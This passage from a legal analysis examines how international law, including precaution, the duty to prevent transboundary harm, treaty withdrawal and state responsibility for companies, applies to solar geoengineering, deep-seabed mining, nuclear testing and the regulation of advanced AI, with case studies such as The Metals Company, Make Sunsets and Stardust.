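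*Precaution Means Non-Use*, by the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, sets out the group's legal case more fully. It replies to a working paper that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published in May 2026. UNEP concluded that solar geoengineering is not a viable response to climate change and is not ready for use. But it also wrote that "precaution does not mean paralysis", in a summary that de Richter posted to a mailing list of geoengineering researchers (*UNEP*, 2026). UNEP would allow limited research under globally coordinated oversight, provided the research does not draw money or attention away from cutting emissions.

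Much of the disagreement is about which danger precaution should guard against. *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search for Climate Safety* (2025) notes the irony that scientists first proposed geoengineering as a precaution they hoped nobody would ever need. Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener, in *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM*, defend comparing the risks a policy reduces with those it adds. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues object that this weighs one speculative risk against another and so permits experiments. They see the dangers of warming as a reason to cut emissions, not to intervene in the climate a second time. That argument works well where emissions cuts can still avert the danger, but it is weaker for a country whose heatwaves will continue for decades regardless of future emissions.

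The burden of proof matters more in practice. If developers must prove that the technology is safe, they are effectively barred from using it, because nobody can prove that. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues rely here on a 2025 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which reversed the burden in environmental matters. But that court has authority only within the inter-American system. In *Pulp Mills* the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden, and its climate opinion treats precaution as a guide to applying other rules. On this approach, precaution affects how carefully a state must assess and respond to a risk, but doesn't settle in advance that the state must refrain.

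The legal case for non-use is weakest against small experiments. A balloon that releases a few kilograms of particles cannot significantly harm another country, so the duty to prevent harm barely applies. The critics' better argument is political. They say experiments attract money and institutions that make later deployment more likely. Scientists from countries that deployment could harm disagree about this. In SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts*, the Ghanaian climate scientist Kwesi Quagraine warns that closing the question would deprive African researchers of funding while the debate went on in richer countries.

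Governments can also endorse precaution without choosing a side. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *From moratorium to mandate*, the EU asked in a statement for the precautionary principle to apply in full, and also promised talks on international governance that would include research.

### Whether states must regulate advanced AI

The duty to prevent harm applies less clearly to advanced AI than to a cloud of particles. The 2001 articles cover harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", and the commission meant to leave out the effects of economic policy, so jobs lost abroad would not count. Damage from an AI system that disabled another country's power grid might count, but the developer's state could argue that the damage came from a criminal's misuse of the system rather than from the decision to build it.

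The articles define risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which is close to how many researchers describe the danger of losing control of a superintelligent system. The duty to consult would be harder to apply, because a state may withhold information that is vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, and most of what a rival would want to know about a leading AI project falls into one of those categories.

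Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They begin with the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. They see no reason to exclude AI from it, since states have extended it from the environment to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Scientists disagree about whether the threat is real, but the principle is meant for dangers that are still uncertain.

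Druzin and colleagues then turn to the right to life, which courts and committees enforce. A state must not kill people arbitrarily, and it must protect them from foreseeable threats, including natural disasters and the activities of private companies. Human-rights bodies have applied this duty to dangers that had not yet materialised, such as a reservoir close to people's homes. Druzin and colleagues conclude that a state must keep assessing the risk from AI, license and supervise developers, and hold them to account if people die. They leave the details of such regulation to others.

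Even if all of this is right, it would only forbid a state from building superintelligence, or letting others build it, without adequate safeguards. The state would have some freedom to choose those safeguards, and a rival that wanted the project stopped would have to show that none could be adequate.

One objection is that precaution developed in environmental law and may not apply outside it. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law, and that some scholars confine it to the environment. *Corfu Channel* makes the duty to prevent harm less vulnerable to this objection, so a state that opposes a foreign AI project may do better to rely on that duty and use precaution only to support it.

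Critics also dispute the probability of harm. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain and that there is no consensus about an existential risk, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of precaution, accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can put a probability on it. They also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This evidence is probably enough to make the risk foreseeable, but it does not show which precautions would work, and a court would find it hard to condemn a state for choosing the wrong ones.

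The most damaging objection is that a state's human-rights duties may not extend to people abroad. Druzin and colleagues rely on the Inter-American Court, which held in 2017 that a state can be responsible when significant environmental damage originating in its territory harms people outside it. They say this "clearly" applies to AI. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a similar theory when six young people from Portugal sued 32 other countries over climate change. It held that being affected by those countries' emissions was not enough to bring the applicants within their human-rights duties.

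The leading AI powers have accepted few of these duties. China has signed but not ratified the main UN treaty that protects the right to life. The United States has ratified it but denies that it applies outside American territory. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right also binds states under customary law, but customary law does not by itself give anyone a court in which to claim the right. Human-rights law also does not yet bind AI companies directly.

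The case law on future threats is also weaker than it seems. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint by Torres Strait islanders against Australia, in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The committee found that Australia had violated other rights of the islanders but not their right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them.

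### Why remedies are weak

A state that breaks the duty must stop, and must repair the harm by restoring what it damaged, paying compensation or formally acknowledging the wrong. The victim first has to connect the harm to a government. That is easy if the government's own aircraft did the spraying. If a company did it, the victim normally has to show that the government failed to control the company with due care. With AI, the victim may not even know which system caused the damage or who ran it. *Corfu Channel* helps somewhat, because the court was willing to draw inferences from circumstantial evidence when only the other state had access to the facts.

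The victim state must then prove that the spraying caused its harm. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of severe drought each year without spraying and a 15% chance with it, so that spraying makes droughts 50% more common. Out of every fifteen droughts that occur under spraying, ten would have happened anyway, so the chance that spraying caused any particular drought is one in three. If the victim has to show that spraying was more likely than not the cause, it will lose unless spraying more than doubled the risk. The 10% is also an estimate from a climate model, which the spraying state can dispute with results from another model.

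The International Court of Justice said in its 2025 opinion that a causal link is harder to establish for climate change than for local pollution, but not impossible. Awards can be small even when the facts are clear. After Nicaragua dug channels through a Costa Rican wetland, Costa Rica claimed about $6.7 million. In 2018 the court awarded it roughly $379,000, of which $120,000 was for the damage to the environment itself.

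Many victim states will never get to court because the other state has not accepted the court's jurisdiction. If the harm reaches the ocean, parties to the Convention on the Law of the Sea can sometimes use its compulsory procedures against each other, but not against states that have not joined, such as the United States. The UN General Assembly can request an advisory opinion without the consent of the state concerned. The opinion can clarify the law but does not oblige anyone to stop.

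### The French tests in the Pacific

France began testing nuclear weapons in the air above French Polynesia in 1966. It had never joined the 1963 treaty that bans such tests. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice. They could detect the fallout on their own soil and knew that French bombs had produced it, but harm was harder to prove because the doses were low. Australia argued that it did not need to prove harm, because France violated its sovereignty by depositing radioactive material on its territory without its consent. A country under a cloud of sulphate particles could make the same argument.

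France refused to appear and denied that the court had jurisdiction, partly because its acceptance of that jurisdiction excluded matters of national defence. In June 1973 the court, by eight votes to six, issued interim orders that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries. France tested that summer and again in 1974. In January 1974 it withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, which did not end the pending cases but prevented new ones on that basis.

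In 1974 French leaders announced that their tests would move underground after that year's series. In December the court held, by nine votes to six, that these statements bound France and that the dispute therefore no longer existed. It never decided whether the atmospheric tests were lawful. Australia and New Zealand got most of what they wanted, though it is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed. France was under heavy diplomatic pressure and could continue its programme without the fallout by testing underground. A government that wanted to cool the planet with airborne particles would have no such alternative, because the particles work only if they spread.

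When France announced another series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen the case. The court refused because its 1974 judgment had concerned tests in the atmosphere. Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented. According to Druzin and colleagues, he reasoned that a state whose activity threatens irreversible damage should have to prove that the activity is safe, since it holds most of the information. France carried out six more explosions and ended its testing in January 1996.

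## How a state stays outside a treaty or leaves it

A government can avoid a treaty's obligations by not joining it. France stayed out of the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the United States out of the treaty on seabed mining, and India, Israel and Pakistan out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that has already joined can leave if the treaty allows withdrawal and it follows the procedure. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later announced that it had left.

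### The bargain over the seabed

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the Area". No member may claim sovereignty over any part of it or appropriate its minerals, because these are the common heritage of mankind. A company that wants to mine the metal-bearing nodules there needs a member state to sponsor it and a contract from the International Seabed Authority (ISA). The company then gets exclusive rights to its site, and all members recognise its ownership of the metal it recovers. The ISA must protect the marine environment and share the financial benefits of mining fairly among countries.

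So far the ISA has allowed companies to explore but not to mine. It has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Many of them cover parts of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, 4.5 million square kilometres of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982 because its seabed mining rules would have limited production and made companies share their technology. A 1994 agreement removed most of what the US government disliked. The United States signed that agreement, but joining the convention requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the full Senate has never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, which was enough to block ratification.

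American companies therefore fall under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which forbids them to explore or mine in international waters without a licence or permit from their own government. The act claims neither sovereignty over the seabed nor ownership of its minerals. Congress meant it as a stopgap, and one of its stated purposes was to encourage a treaty that would define the common heritage of mankind. Britain, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union passed similar laws in the 1980s, but all of them, or their successor states, later joined the convention.

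A company can choose between the two systems by setting up a subsidiary in the right country. *Assessing the feasibility of deep-seabed mining of polymetallic nodules in the Area* explains that Lockheed Martin, an American company, held ISA exploration contracts through a British subsidiary because the United States could not sponsor it. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, already had ISA contracts through subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga when it applied for American permits through a US subsidiary.

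### From a missed deadline to a permit application

The 1994 agreement lets a member that plans to apply for a mining contract demand that the International Seabed Authority (ISA) finish its mining rules within two years. Nauru did this in 2021 on behalf of The Metals Company's subsidiary, and the ISA missed the July 2023 deadline. Its governing council must now consider and provisionally approve an application even if the rules are unfinished, but the council has repeatedly said that nobody should mine without them. It missed its own 2025 target for finishing the rules and delayed them again in July 2026, as Eco-Business reported in *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. Some of the delay is deliberate, since more than 40 governments want a moratorium until scientists know more about the damage.

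In April 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling officials to speed up permits under the 1980 act. *The United States to Issue Licenses and Permits for Commercial Seabed Mining* (2025) notes that the order mentions neither the ISA nor international law. The Metals Company applied within days. Its chief executive, Gerard Barron, said "Member states cannot have it both ways" and accused them of breaching the convention themselves by failing to deliver the rules.

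Under the old American regulations, a company had to hold an exploration licence before it could apply for a permit to mine commercially. A rule that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issued on 21 January 2026 lets companies apply for both at once. The Metals Company then submitted a combined application for about 65,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Sri Lanka. NOAA published the application in August, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026).

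On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application from the company. One of them, the Center for Biological Diversity, says in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) that the agency withheld documents the 1980 act required it to publish, including environmental studies. The case is about American procedure, not the rights of other countries. If the groups win, NOAA may have to publish the documents and take public comments, which would delay the company but not forbid it to mine.

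The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide on the licence and the permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (9 November 2026). Approval would make the United States the first country to authorise commercial mining of the international seabed.

A lease sale in November 2026 raises different legal questions because it concerned American waters. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that one company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. The convention recognises a coastal state's sole right to the minerals of its own continental shelf. Other governments may object to the environmental damage, but they cannot claim that the United States is taking a shared resource or bypassing the ISA.

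### Whether common heritage binds outsiders

In June 2025 the United States told the members of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea that the convention's seabed mining rules do not bind it and do not reflect customary international law. It regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing or laying cables. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which the United States did join, lists four such freedoms. Mining is not one of them, but the list is open-ended.

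The ISA's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, had already rejected this view in April, saying that no state may exploit the Area's minerals outside the convention, even a state that never ratified it. The European Commission and China agreed. Antsygina reports in *The ISA's Proposed Advisory Opinion and the Obligations of State Parties* that 39 member states and the African Group, which represents 49 countries, have reaffirmed that only the ISA has authority over the Area. Some delegations suggested that common heritage may be a peremptory rule, in which case no state could exempt itself by objecting.

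Eastwood, Chung and Samsonova defend the American side in *UNCLOS Articles 137 and 139*. They argue that the ban on claiming seabed minerals was new in 1982 and that members obey it because the treaty requires them to. Nearly all the governments that call it customary law are members. In 1970, the American lawyer Richard Baxter described this common difficulty in proving customary law. As more states join a treaty, fewer remain outside it whose behaviour could show that its rules bind everyone.

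Antsygina thinks the test for custom could still be met. Most of the world's states belong to the ISA, many have written its role into their own laws, and a customary rule can form without every state taking part.

Even if the rule is customary law, the United States may be exempt as a persistent objector. Eastwood and colleagues say that it has always claimed the right to mine and kept its licensing law in force. But in 1970 it voted for a General Assembly declaration that called the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, and the 1980 act uses the same phrase. From the 1990s until 2025 it did little more than renew old exploration licences, though it never said that the law obliged it to hold back. This record makes it hard for the United States to claim that it always rejected common heritage, but it can more easily claim that it never accepted the ISA as the only body that can license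 mining.

It is also unclear what the rule forbids. Some scholars whom Antsygina cites read it as a ban on all mining outside the ISA. Others think a state complies if it claims no sovereignty, ownership or exclusive rights over the seabed, which is how Congress worded the 1980 act. One of them, Rüdiger Wolfrum, wrote that common heritage, so far as it is custom, contains no moratorium on mining by individual states. The evidence for a customary ban on owning the seabed is fairly good, because even the United States disclaims ownership. There is much less evidence that custom requires a non-member to get the ISA's permission to mine. However, disclaiming ownership of the seabed does not fully answer the objection that a company that digs up nodules and sells them is treating them as its own.

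The ISA's secretariat has proposed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an advisory opinion. The questions would be whether the ban on appropriation has become customary law, and what members must do about claims and minerals that bypass the ISA. Antsygina points out that the chamber could answer most of this by discussing members' duties, without ruling on the conduct of the United States. She thought it far from certain that the ISA's assembly would agree to request the opinion.

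### Pollution duties without the licensing system

*The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that some duties bind the United States even if it is right about licensing. The convention has one part on who may mine the Area and another on protecting the sea from pollution, and Mathlouthi argues that the two are separable. In this view, a non-member may reject the licensing bargain, but customary law still requires it to prevent pollution, act with due diligence and assess environmental effects in advance. Mathlouthi's evidence includes American practice and the obligations the United States accepted in the 1958 convention.

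This argument avoids the weakest point in the case for common heritage. The United States has often said that much of the Law of the Sea Convention reflects customary law, but has never said this about the part on mining. The argument also fits the physical facts, because collecting nodules stirs up sediment and ships discharge more of it when they separate the ore from the water. Currents carry these plumes beyond the licensed area, perhaps into a site that the ISA has given to someone else.

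One provision of the treaty requires members to regulate seabed mining by their own ships and companies at least as strictly as the international rules do. Mathlouthi accepts that the United States has no treaty obligation to do this, but he would use the provision as evidence of the care that any state should take. The International Seabed Authority has not finished its mining rules, so there is little to compare American standards with. Mathlouthi concedes this, but maintains that some comparison is still possible.

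The 1972 London Convention on dumping at sea leaves another gap because it excludes waste from seabed mining, on the assumption that a seabed regime would deal with it. A state that licenses mining outside the International Seabed Authority (ISA) benefits from this exclusion without accepting the regime that was supposed to justify it. Mathlouthi concludes that leaving the collective system concentrates responsibility on the state that issues the licence rather than reducing it.

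Even if he is right, these duties affect how the United States may mine more than they affect its right to mine. The 1980 act already requires companies to use the best available technology to protect the environment, so NOAA could argue that it meets the standard. An objector would have to show that the agency's assessment was inadequate or that a plume caused significant harm, and would still need a court with jurisdiction.

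### What a company can lose

The Metals Company has more to lose than the United States, because its subsidiaries hold contracts with the ISA. In 2025 the ISA's council ordered an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their obligations. In March 2026 the ISA asked the subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga whether they had helped, directly or indirectly, to appropriate the Area's minerals outside the convention, or had shared data from their contracts. Much of the seabed in the American applications overlaps with the subsidiaries' ISA sites.

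Both subsidiaries sued the ISA at the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the first contractors to do so. ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) summarises the interim order of 18 July in the Nauru subsidiary's case. The chamber told the ISA to follow due process and explain its questions, but did not suspend the inquiry. A few days later the ISA extended the Nauru subsidiary's contract by five years. The Tongan subsidiary's contract expires on 11 January 2027.

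Even after the extension, the ISA can end a contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations, as Antsygina explains in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*. It would have to get around the usual rule that companies with the same owner are separate legal persons, so one is not responsible for what another does. Judge Kriangsak Kittichaisaree wrote that the chamber may later consider whether the subsidiaries are misusing this rule to evade treaty obligations. If the ISA did end the contracts, it could offer the sites to other companies, and two companies might then claim the same nodules under different systems.

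The company also risks losing secure ownership of what it mines. Article 137 of the convention forbids members to recognise rights to minerals that anyone takes from the Area outside the convention's rules. If a cargo of nodules reached a smelter in a member state, somebody could ask a local court to rule that the seller did not own it. Eastwood and colleagues reply that ownership of goods normally depends on domestic law, and that Article 137 does not cancel that ownership everywhere. Nobody has tested this, but a bank or buyer may dislike the uncertainty whichever side is right.

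Suppliers could be a problem even sooner. Applicants for an American licence must show that they will have the technology they need, and most plan to get it from foreign partners. American Deep Sea Minerals lists four suitable ships, which fly the flags of the Bahamas, the Cook Islands and New Zealand. The Metals Company plans to use the *Hidden Gem*, which flies Malta's flag. All four countries are members of the convention. Lathrop argues in *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure* that Article 139 obliges them to keep their companies and ships out of such projects, though most members have not yet passed the necessary laws.

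Eastwood and colleagues think Article 139 applies only to a state that sponsors an ISA contractor. Antsygina finds no such limit in the article's wording but notes that the surrounding rules all assume a sponsor. Even on Lathrop's reading, a government would only have to make reasonable efforts, not guarantee success. The dispute matters most for governments that would rather do nothing. A government that wants to close its ports to the nodules, or forbid its companies to insure the ships, can usually do so under its own law whether or not the convention obliges it to.

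*Combating unregulated mining* (Wang, 2026) proposes copying the measures that governments use against illegal and unregulated fishing, such as port controls and restrictions on sales. These measures affect even vessels from countries that never joined the fishing treaties, because the vessels still need somewhere to land their catch. A mining company that could refine and sell everything in the United States would be less exposed to such measures, but none of the applicants seems able to do without foreign partners.

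### Countries that never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. India called this discriminatory and refused to join. It exploded its first device in 1974, and in May 1998 both India and Pakistan carried out several tests. The Security Council condemned these tests and urged both countries to join the treaty, but could not accuse them of breaking a treaty they had not joined. Israel, the third holdout, has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

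Staying outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not release India from its other promises. The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear explosion came from a reactor that Canada had supplied on condition that India use it for peaceful purposes. India said the explosion was peaceful, but Canada disagreed and ended nuclear cooperation with India.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have a weaker legal claim against outsiders than members of the Law of the Sea Convention. Seabed nodules lie beyond every country's jurisdiction, so members of the Convention can say that the United States is taking something in which they have a share. A country that makes a bomb from its own uranium takes nothing from other countries, even if it frightens its neighbours. As the International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case, no general rule limits the weapons a state may have.

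Nuclear-armed states have also worked to prevent such a rule from forming. In 2017, 122 governments adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The following year, the five recognised nuclear powers jointly declared that the treaty would not bind them and that they did not accept that it contributed to customary law. They objected early and clearly, whereas the United States said very little about the seabed for decades.

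### North Korea's withdrawal

Some treaties are easier to leave than others. A state can leave the Law of the Sea Convention on one year's notice without giving a reason. It would still be bound by any duties that exist as customary law, and it could hardly claim to be a persistent objector to the mining rules after having accepted them.

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must notify all the other members and the Security Council three months in advance and say what those events are. The delay gives other governments time to negotiate or to bring the matter to the Council before the member's obligations end.

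North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 international inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, and they later asked to see two sites it had kept from them. On 12 March 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal, citing American military exercises and the inspectors' alleged bias. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was ending the suspension and would leave the treaty the next day. It tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

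North Korea argued that the notice period had paused in 1993 with one day left. But Article X does not provide for a pause. Under the general law of treaties, a state can revoke a notice before it takes effect, and if North Korea did so in 1993, it needed to give new notice and wait another three months. On this view, it remained a member until at least April 2003. Anything it did to build a weapon in those months would then be a breach, but this alone would not make the 2006 test a breach.

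North Korea was still a member in 2006 only if its withdrawal never took effect. Some governments and lawyers doubted that its reasons qualified as extraordinary events, or that a state already breaking the treaty could escape it by leaving. But Article X lets the withdrawing state decide whether its supreme interests are in danger, so other states have little basis for challenging that decision unless they argue that it was made in bad faith. The article also does not require a state to be in compliance before it withdraws. The better-established rule is that withdrawal ends future obligations but does not excuse earlier breaches, and the Security Council affirmed this in 2009.

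The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never decided whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. At a treaty meeting in 2003, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody had to rule on whether the country was absent or no longer a member. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, the Security Council demanded that it retract its announcement of withdrawal, without saying whether the withdrawal had been valid. The Council also imposed sanctions and ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons. That order binds North Korea as a member of the United Nations, whether or not it ever left the treaty.

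## Companies that act before governments agree

A company always works under some state's law, so The Metals Company needed an American permit before it could mine without approval from the International Seabed Authority (ISA). International law places few duties on companies. A firm that signs a contract with the ISA owes duties under it, but a company that releases particles or trains an AI system usually has no such contract. A government that objects to a foreign company's actions therefore has to complain to another government and show why that government should be held responsible for them.

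### When a state answers for a company

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a private company's conduct does not normally count as the state's. It does if the company exercises public powers that the law has given it, if it acts on the state's instructions or under its control, or if the state later adopts the act as its own. The International Court of Justice has read "control" narrowly. In the Nicaragua case, it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the rebels, but it would not treat their abuses as American acts without proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in question. By that standard, a licence or a subsidy does not make a company's conduct the state's. If a government hired a company to spray particles, however, the spraying would count as the state's conduct because the company would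 be acting on its instructions.

Even if a company's conduct is not attributable to a state, the state may have breached its own duty to prevent transboundary harm by failing to regulate the company with due diligence. The court applied this reasoning to private emitters of greenhouse gases in its 2025 climate opinion. The duty falls most clearly on the state where the company operates. It is less settled for the state where the company is registered, which may have no power to inspect a site in another country.

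Some treaties go further. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for states, and the United States, which wanted room for companies. It makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out, and requires states to authorise and continually supervise the private ones. Most lawyers take this to mean that a satellite company's breach counts as its state's breach, without proof that the state instructed the company or was careless. Under Article VII, any state that launched a satellite, procured its launch or provided the launch site is also liable for damage the satellite causes.

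Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires authorisation from one state, not the consent of everyone the satellite passes over. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved a prototype satellite from Reflect Orbital, a Californian start-up, and other governments had no vote in the decision. The satellite is meant to unfold an 18-metre reflector and direct sunlight to the ground after dark. *This Startup Wants to Use Space Mirrors to Light Up Earth* (Rabie, 2026) reports that the company plans up to 50,000 such mirrors and that the plan has raised concerns about astronomers' view of the sky.

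The law of the sea makes a state less responsible for its companies. Nauru wanted to sponsor a seabed mining company but feared it could not afford the liability, so in 2010 the ISA asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber what sponsoring states' obligations and liabilities were. The chamber answered in 2011 that a sponsoring state must pass and enforce suitable laws, apply precaution and see that the company assesses its environmental effects. A state that does all this is not liable for the damage its company causes. Because victims might then go unpaid if the company had no money, the chamber suggested a trust fund. It also refused to set an easier general standard for poor countries, because companies might then seek out "sponsoring States 'of convenience'".

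No treaty of either kind covers solar geoengineering or advanced AI, so for those technologies an objector has to rely on the general rules.

### The iron off Haida Gwaii

In the summer of 2012, a fishing boat spread roughly 100 tonnes of iron compounds over the Pacific, more than 300 kilometres west of Haida Gwaii, an archipelago off British Columbia. The Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation had organised the trip with the American entrepreneur Russ George. The company belonged to the village of Old Massett, which had put about C$2.5 million into the project. Iron feeds plankton, and the company hoped that more plankton would mean more salmon and that it could sell carbon credits for the carbon dioxide the plankton absorbed.

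When the news came out that October, the Council of the Haida Nation distanced itself from the release, and environmental groups accused the company of breaking two international agreements. The parties to the treaties on dumping at sea had resolved in 2008 that states should not allow ocean fertilisation except for legitimate scientific research, and the parties to the biodiversity convention had adopted a similar decision. Neither agreement was binding, but Canadian law requires a permit for disposal at sea, even on the high seas if the ship is Canadian or loads in Canada. The company replied that it was restoring a fishery and not disposing of anything. Officers searched its offices in March 2013, but no reported prosecution followed.

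The release affected the rules more than the company. In 2013 the parties to the newer dumping treaty, the London Protocol, adopted an amendment that would require states to ban ocean fertilisation except for research, and to license that research. Two-thirds of the parties must accept the amendment before it takes effect, and a decade later only a handful had.

### Balloons over Mexico and Nevada

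Make Sunsets, an American start-up with two employees, fills weather balloons with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" for the sunlight the gas is supposed to reflect. It launched its first balloons in Mexico in 2022 (Poulin, *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*). On 13 January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit such experiments and stop them if necessary. The announcement, Conacyt's *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México* (2023), said that the company had asked neither the government nor nearby communities, and that it did not know what its experiment had achieved because it had not monitored or recovered the balloons. ETC Group's *Mexico sets a global precautionary example by stopping solar geoengineering experiments* (2023) said that Make Sunsets lacked permits, a Mexican business licence and the consent of the Indigenous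 peoples whose land it used.

Mexico cited precaution, the treaty that protects the ozone layer and the 2010 decision on geoengineering under the biodiversity convention. It hardly needed these grounds, because a state may forbid almost any activity in its own territory and airspace. Mexico announced a plan to prohibit the launches, not a new statute, although American officials and journalists soon called the plan a ban. Even so, the announcement led the company to say it would cease its Mexican operations "(if there were any)". Gizmodo noted that the company's co-founder, Luke Iseman, had given conflicting accounts of what he had launched.

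Make Sunsets moved to Nevada and California. In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded details of its operations under the Clean Air Act. The EPA (2025) counted over 124 launches and said it did not know where they took place or where the gas came from. The company disclosed that it had released about 0.1 tons in total. According to Poulin, it was still launching in February 2026. Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters* quotes the lawyer David Bookbinder as saying that a century of such launches would not match two days of sulphur dioxide from an industrial plant. Laws that regulate pollutants by quantity are a poor fit for a company whose releases are tiny but whose stated aim is to cool the planet. A lack of money may stop the company before regulation does. Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reported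 on 2 December that it had enough cash for 13 months.

### A satellite launch after a refusal

Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, asked the FCC in 2017 for permission to operate four satellites, each about 10 centimetres square and less than 3 centimetres thick. The FCC refused in December because it doubted that the American tracking network could reliably follow anything so small, and operators need to know where objects are to steer around them. On 12 January 2018 an Indian government rocket put the four satellites into orbit anyway, along with 27 others. The American broker that had arranged the launch said that customers were responsible for getting their own licences.

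The United States was responsible for the satellites under Article VI, and India could have been liable as a launching state if they had hit something. The satellites hit nothing, and no government brought a claim. The FCC acted under American communications law. In December 2018 Swarm paid $900,000 and accepted a period of closer supervision. The sum was small for a company that wanted to run a commercial network, but the FCC could also refuse the licences the network needed, which probably worried Swarm more. Swarm obeyed the rules from then on. The FCC approved 150 of its satellites in 2019, and SpaceX bought the company in 2021.

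### Stardust's promise to wait

Stardust Solutions has more money than the other companies and has promised to be more patient. Three Israeli physicists founded it in 2023, registered it in Delaware and based it near Tel Aviv. By September 2026 it had raised $75 million, hired lobbyists in Washington and begun to seek governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). SRM360's *What's New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?* reports that this total exceeds the solar geoengineering funding of any single government or philanthropic donor. Britain comes closest, with about $64 million.

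Stardust is developing solid particles to replace sulphur dioxide, along with equipment to spray and monitor them. It says it will not deploy them itself. E&E News' *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* describes a voluntary code of conduct and the founders' assurance that they would allow use only if a national government decided on it. That promise would still let the company work for a government that acts alone. Stardust's policy paper, *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. It calls deployment "premature" and predicts that any lasting programme would need several states to authorise, finance and oversee it. It also proposes marking each batch of particles chemically, so that anyone who sampled the stratosphere could trace the particles to their maker and identify unauthorised ones.

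Critics say a company should not write the rules for its own product. Shuchi Talati, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, points out in SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* that nobody can independently verify whether Stardust follows its principles. Her colleague Thompson (2026), in *Reading the Signals*, adds that the monitoring scheme depends on particles the company hopes to supply and a marking technique it is patenting. The scientists Keith and Visioni worry that such a company will later have a reason to lobby for the use of its services, since it earns money only if somebody pays for them.

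Stardust's record gives these critics some support. SRM360's *Stardust* reports that the company told potential investors in 2023 about outdoor experiments it had not made public. Stardust says these were equipment checks with materials such as air-show smoke. But the company kept its promise to disclose what its particles are made of, announcing in May 2026 that they consist of silica and calcium carbonate. It had also planned to start testing them inside an aircraft in April 2026, drawing in stratospheric air instead of releasing the particles, but according to later reports it has no current plans for outdoor tests.

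No government has used the law against Stardust. Thompson says the company operates within current regulations, and laboratory work harms nobody abroad. Governments have not agreed on new rules either. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on solar geoengineering and adopted neither (Lazard, *Planetary Power*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, Kushnir and three people who co-wrote the policy paper still presented deployment as a decision the world had not made (*Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, 2026).

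### Looking for the most permissive place

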